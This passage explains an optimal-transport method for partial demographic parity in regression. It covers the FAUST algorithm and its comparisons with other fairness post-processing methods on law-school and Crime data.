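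A penalty avoids this. Generali Lince and colleagues extend the theory of Divol and Gaucher to partial parity, again for two groups. They penalise the squared W2 distance between the two surpluses, multiplied by the size of a surplus. This penalty is never smaller than the squared W2 distance between the groups' predictions. In the best plan, a person with signal d₁ moves a fraction

λ|d₁|/(1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|))

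of the way towards their partner's η. In the example the signals are ±0.04, so with λ = 1 each person moves about 4% of the way, compared with 50% under exact parity. If the split between the fields were 80% to 20%, the signals would be ±1.2 and each person would move 35% of the way.

The FAUST algorithm estimates η and d, solves the transport problem on a sample, and fits a regression that extends the result to new people. It processes about 10,000 records in seconds and runs up to 28 times faster than the unlabelled post-processing method.

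Over ten random splits of the law-school and Crime data, FAUST matched or beat both that method and FRAPPÉ, the neural-network correction of Ţifrea and colleagues. FRAPPÉ became unstable and failed to reach parity as the constraint tightened. Models with the W2 penalty also had better trade-offs than those with a total variation penalty, even when disparity was measured by total variation.

Generali Lince and colleagues also tested guessing each person's group and applying the group-aware formula to the guess. This generally fails to produce parity because the formula makes predictions independent of the guessed group, but among people with the same guess, predictions can still differ by actual group. On the Crime data, its trade-off was worse than that of the unlabelled post-processing method. If a company has an imperfect record of group membership, such as a self-reported field with errors,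 the theory instead allows it to treat that record as one more feature when estimating η and d.
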